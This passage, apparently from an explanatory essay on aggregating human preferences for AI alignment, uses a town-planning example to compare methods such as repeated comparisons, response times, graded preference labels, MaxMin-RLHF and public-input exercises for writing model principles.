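With only one comparison per person, the planner also can't tell an indifferent town from a bitterly divided one. If all residents are indifferent between the reserve and the park, about half will pick each. The same happens if half desperately want the reserve and the rest desperately want the park. Halpern and colleagues explain that this rules out any method that tries to avoid leaving some people very unhappy, because the planner can't tell whether such people exist.

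The planner could tell these towns apart by asking everyone the same question twice. Indifferent people would repeat their answer half the time, while desperate people would almost always repeat it. In the 44% example, about 58% of raters would give the same answer twice, compared with 51% if every rater had a 44% chance of picking A. From that difference, the planner could tell that the raters don't all feel the same way. In practice people would remember their first answer, so researchers study methods that ask two different questions.

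*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each person's preferences as an arrow whose direction shows how much they care about one feature of an answer relative to another. The paper proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, and that two are enough to learn how preferences vary across the population. This is consistent with the 44% example because the comparisons cover many different trade-offs, such as a small food store against a large park. After reallocation, Ana would choose even a small store over a large park, and her willingness to give up the large park shows how strong her preference is.

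The proof assumes that every arrow has the same length. This removes amplification in advance, as normalisation does. The proof also requires that developers can find a pair of answers for every possible trade-off, which may be difficult if few answers differ only in the features they want to test.

### Timing the answers

People also tend to decide faster when they care more. Psychologists often model a decision as a needle that jitters between two marks until it reaches one of them. A stronger preference pulls the needle harder, so it arrives sooner. If *v* is the strength of the preference and *b* is the distance to each mark, which represents how cautious the person is, the average decision time is

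$$\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The table puts *v* on the same scale as the earlier example.

| Strength of preference | Chance of picking the preferred answer | Average time, relative to an indifferent person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 10% |

Someone with a preference of 20 makes practically the same choices as someone with a preference of 10, but in half the time. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and response times together reveal a population's average strength of preference. Their method works with only one choice per person and no record of who made it. In the 44% example, it would correctly put A ahead.

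The improvement was small on real data. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices in which 98 people picked either a smaller payment today or a larger one later. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with the participants' average preferences, their method, which uses response times, scored about 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for choices alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a signal of preference strength when training reward models, but standard datasets for training language models don't yet include them.

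Response times could detect amplification, whereas equal scales remove it by design. But Echenique and colleagues assume everyone is equally cautious, and trauma may make that false. If a question about food reminds Ana of the siege, she may stop for a minute before answering, and the method would record her as nearly indifferent. Choices alone can't correct this, because somebody who cares half as much but is twice as cautious makes the same choices. A rater who knew that answers were timed could also fake a strong preference by clicking quickly.

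### Asking how much better

The more direct approach is to ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. Meta did this for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. Raters marked their chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. In training, stronger labels came with a larger margin, so the reward model had to score the chosen answer further above the other to avoid a penalty. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four labels.

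Margins would not help Ana if she marked the reserve as significantly better while Ben and Chloe each marked the park as slightly better. Without margins, the best-fitting scores put the park ahead by 0.69. With margins of 3 for Ana and 1 for each of the others, the park's lead grows to 1.03. This happens because each comparison's influence on the gap in scores is capped at 1, whatever its margin. Ana's influence was already 0.67, so her larger margin can't add much to it, while Ben's and Chloe's smaller margins can add more to their combined influence in the other direction.

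NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset (2024) also records strength, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Its developers tested a different formula, which multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the strength of the preference. Ana's comparison would then count three times as much as Ben's or Chloe's, and the reserve would come out ahead by 0.41. So two developers could collect nearly identical labels from the town and train models that recommend different projects.

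Ge and colleagues show that graded labels can also replace the second question. If raters say only whether they strongly prefer an answer, one response per person is enough to learn how preferences vary across the population. But this again requires everyone's arrow to have the same length. It also requires "strongly" to mean the same thing to everyone, which is doubtful if hardship changes how people use a scale. Graded labels also tempt raters to exaggerate again, since they can click "much better" every time without penalty.

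### Protecting the people a model serves worst

Another approach tries to improve results for the group that the model serves worst, rather than the average result across groups. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version for language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups. In their experiments, this improved results for minority groups by more than 33% over standard training, without worsening them for majority groups.

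Under this rule, a group's size doesn't matter, so one survivor could have as much influence as a thousand neighbours. But a stronger preference can reduce the survivor's influence. Suppose each resident gets a score of 0 from the project they like less, Ana gets 7 from the reserve, and Ben and Chloe get 2 each from the park. Either project leaves somebody with 0, so the rule recommends a lottery that gives the reserve a two in nine chance and everyone an expected score of about 1.6. If Ana wanted the reserve twice as much, its chance would fall to one in eight, because a smaller chance would be enough to match her expected score to the others'.

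The outcome also depends on where zero is set. If everyone instead gets 0 from the reserve, the park gives Ana −7, and the rule always chooses the reserve. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, because only the gaps between them affect the model's predictions, so the developers have to choose one. The rule also protects whoever gets the lowest score from the model, who may not be the person with the hardest life. The music teacher could get the lowest score if she dislikes every answer. Dora might get no protection if the method groups her with people who share her mild preferences instead of with other survivors.

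*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a more flexible method, which maximises total welfare while limiting how much any person or group can lose. It includes max-min protection as a special case. If the town ruled that nobody may lose more than 5, the planner would have to build the reserve, since Ana would lose 7 if the park were built, while Ben and Chloe would lose only 2 each if the reserve were built. But Ben could block the reserve by claiming that he would lose 6.

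Wojtowicz and colleagues also study rules under which nobody can gain by lying. Two of these rules remove the incentive for such exaggeration by giving stronger preferences no extra weight. One takes a vote on each question. The other picks a person at random and follows their preferences, so Ana would have a one in three chance of getting the reserve however much she wanted it.

Their formula for total welfare also has a separate weight for each person. A developer who thought survivors deserved more influence could give them larger weights, but the mathematics works with any weights, so it can't determine what Ana's should be. None of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey gives raters extra weight for past hardship. Some group raters by demographics or by patterns in their preferences, and others adapt a model to each user.

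### Public input into the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. The organisers grouped participants by how they voted and scored each principle by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement together, which favoured principles with support in every group. With two groups, a principle supported by 90% of one and 20% of the other would score 0.18, while a principle supported by 60% of both would score 0.36.

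This gives a small group more protection than a simple majority vote does, but it doesn't account for what participants have lived through or how strongly they feel. Survivors would benefit only if enough of them took part and voted differently from everyone else. Dora and Ana might well end up in different groups.

In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than a thousand people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company then chose which of the resulting suggestions to adopt. A participant's influence therefore depended partly on how persuasive the company's staff found their views, a judgment that is harder to inspect than a numerical weight.

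Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists the vulnerability of the people involved among the things Claude should consider when weighing possible harms. That could lead Claude to take more care with a frightened survivor asking for help, but it doesn't give survivors a larger say over what the constitution contains.
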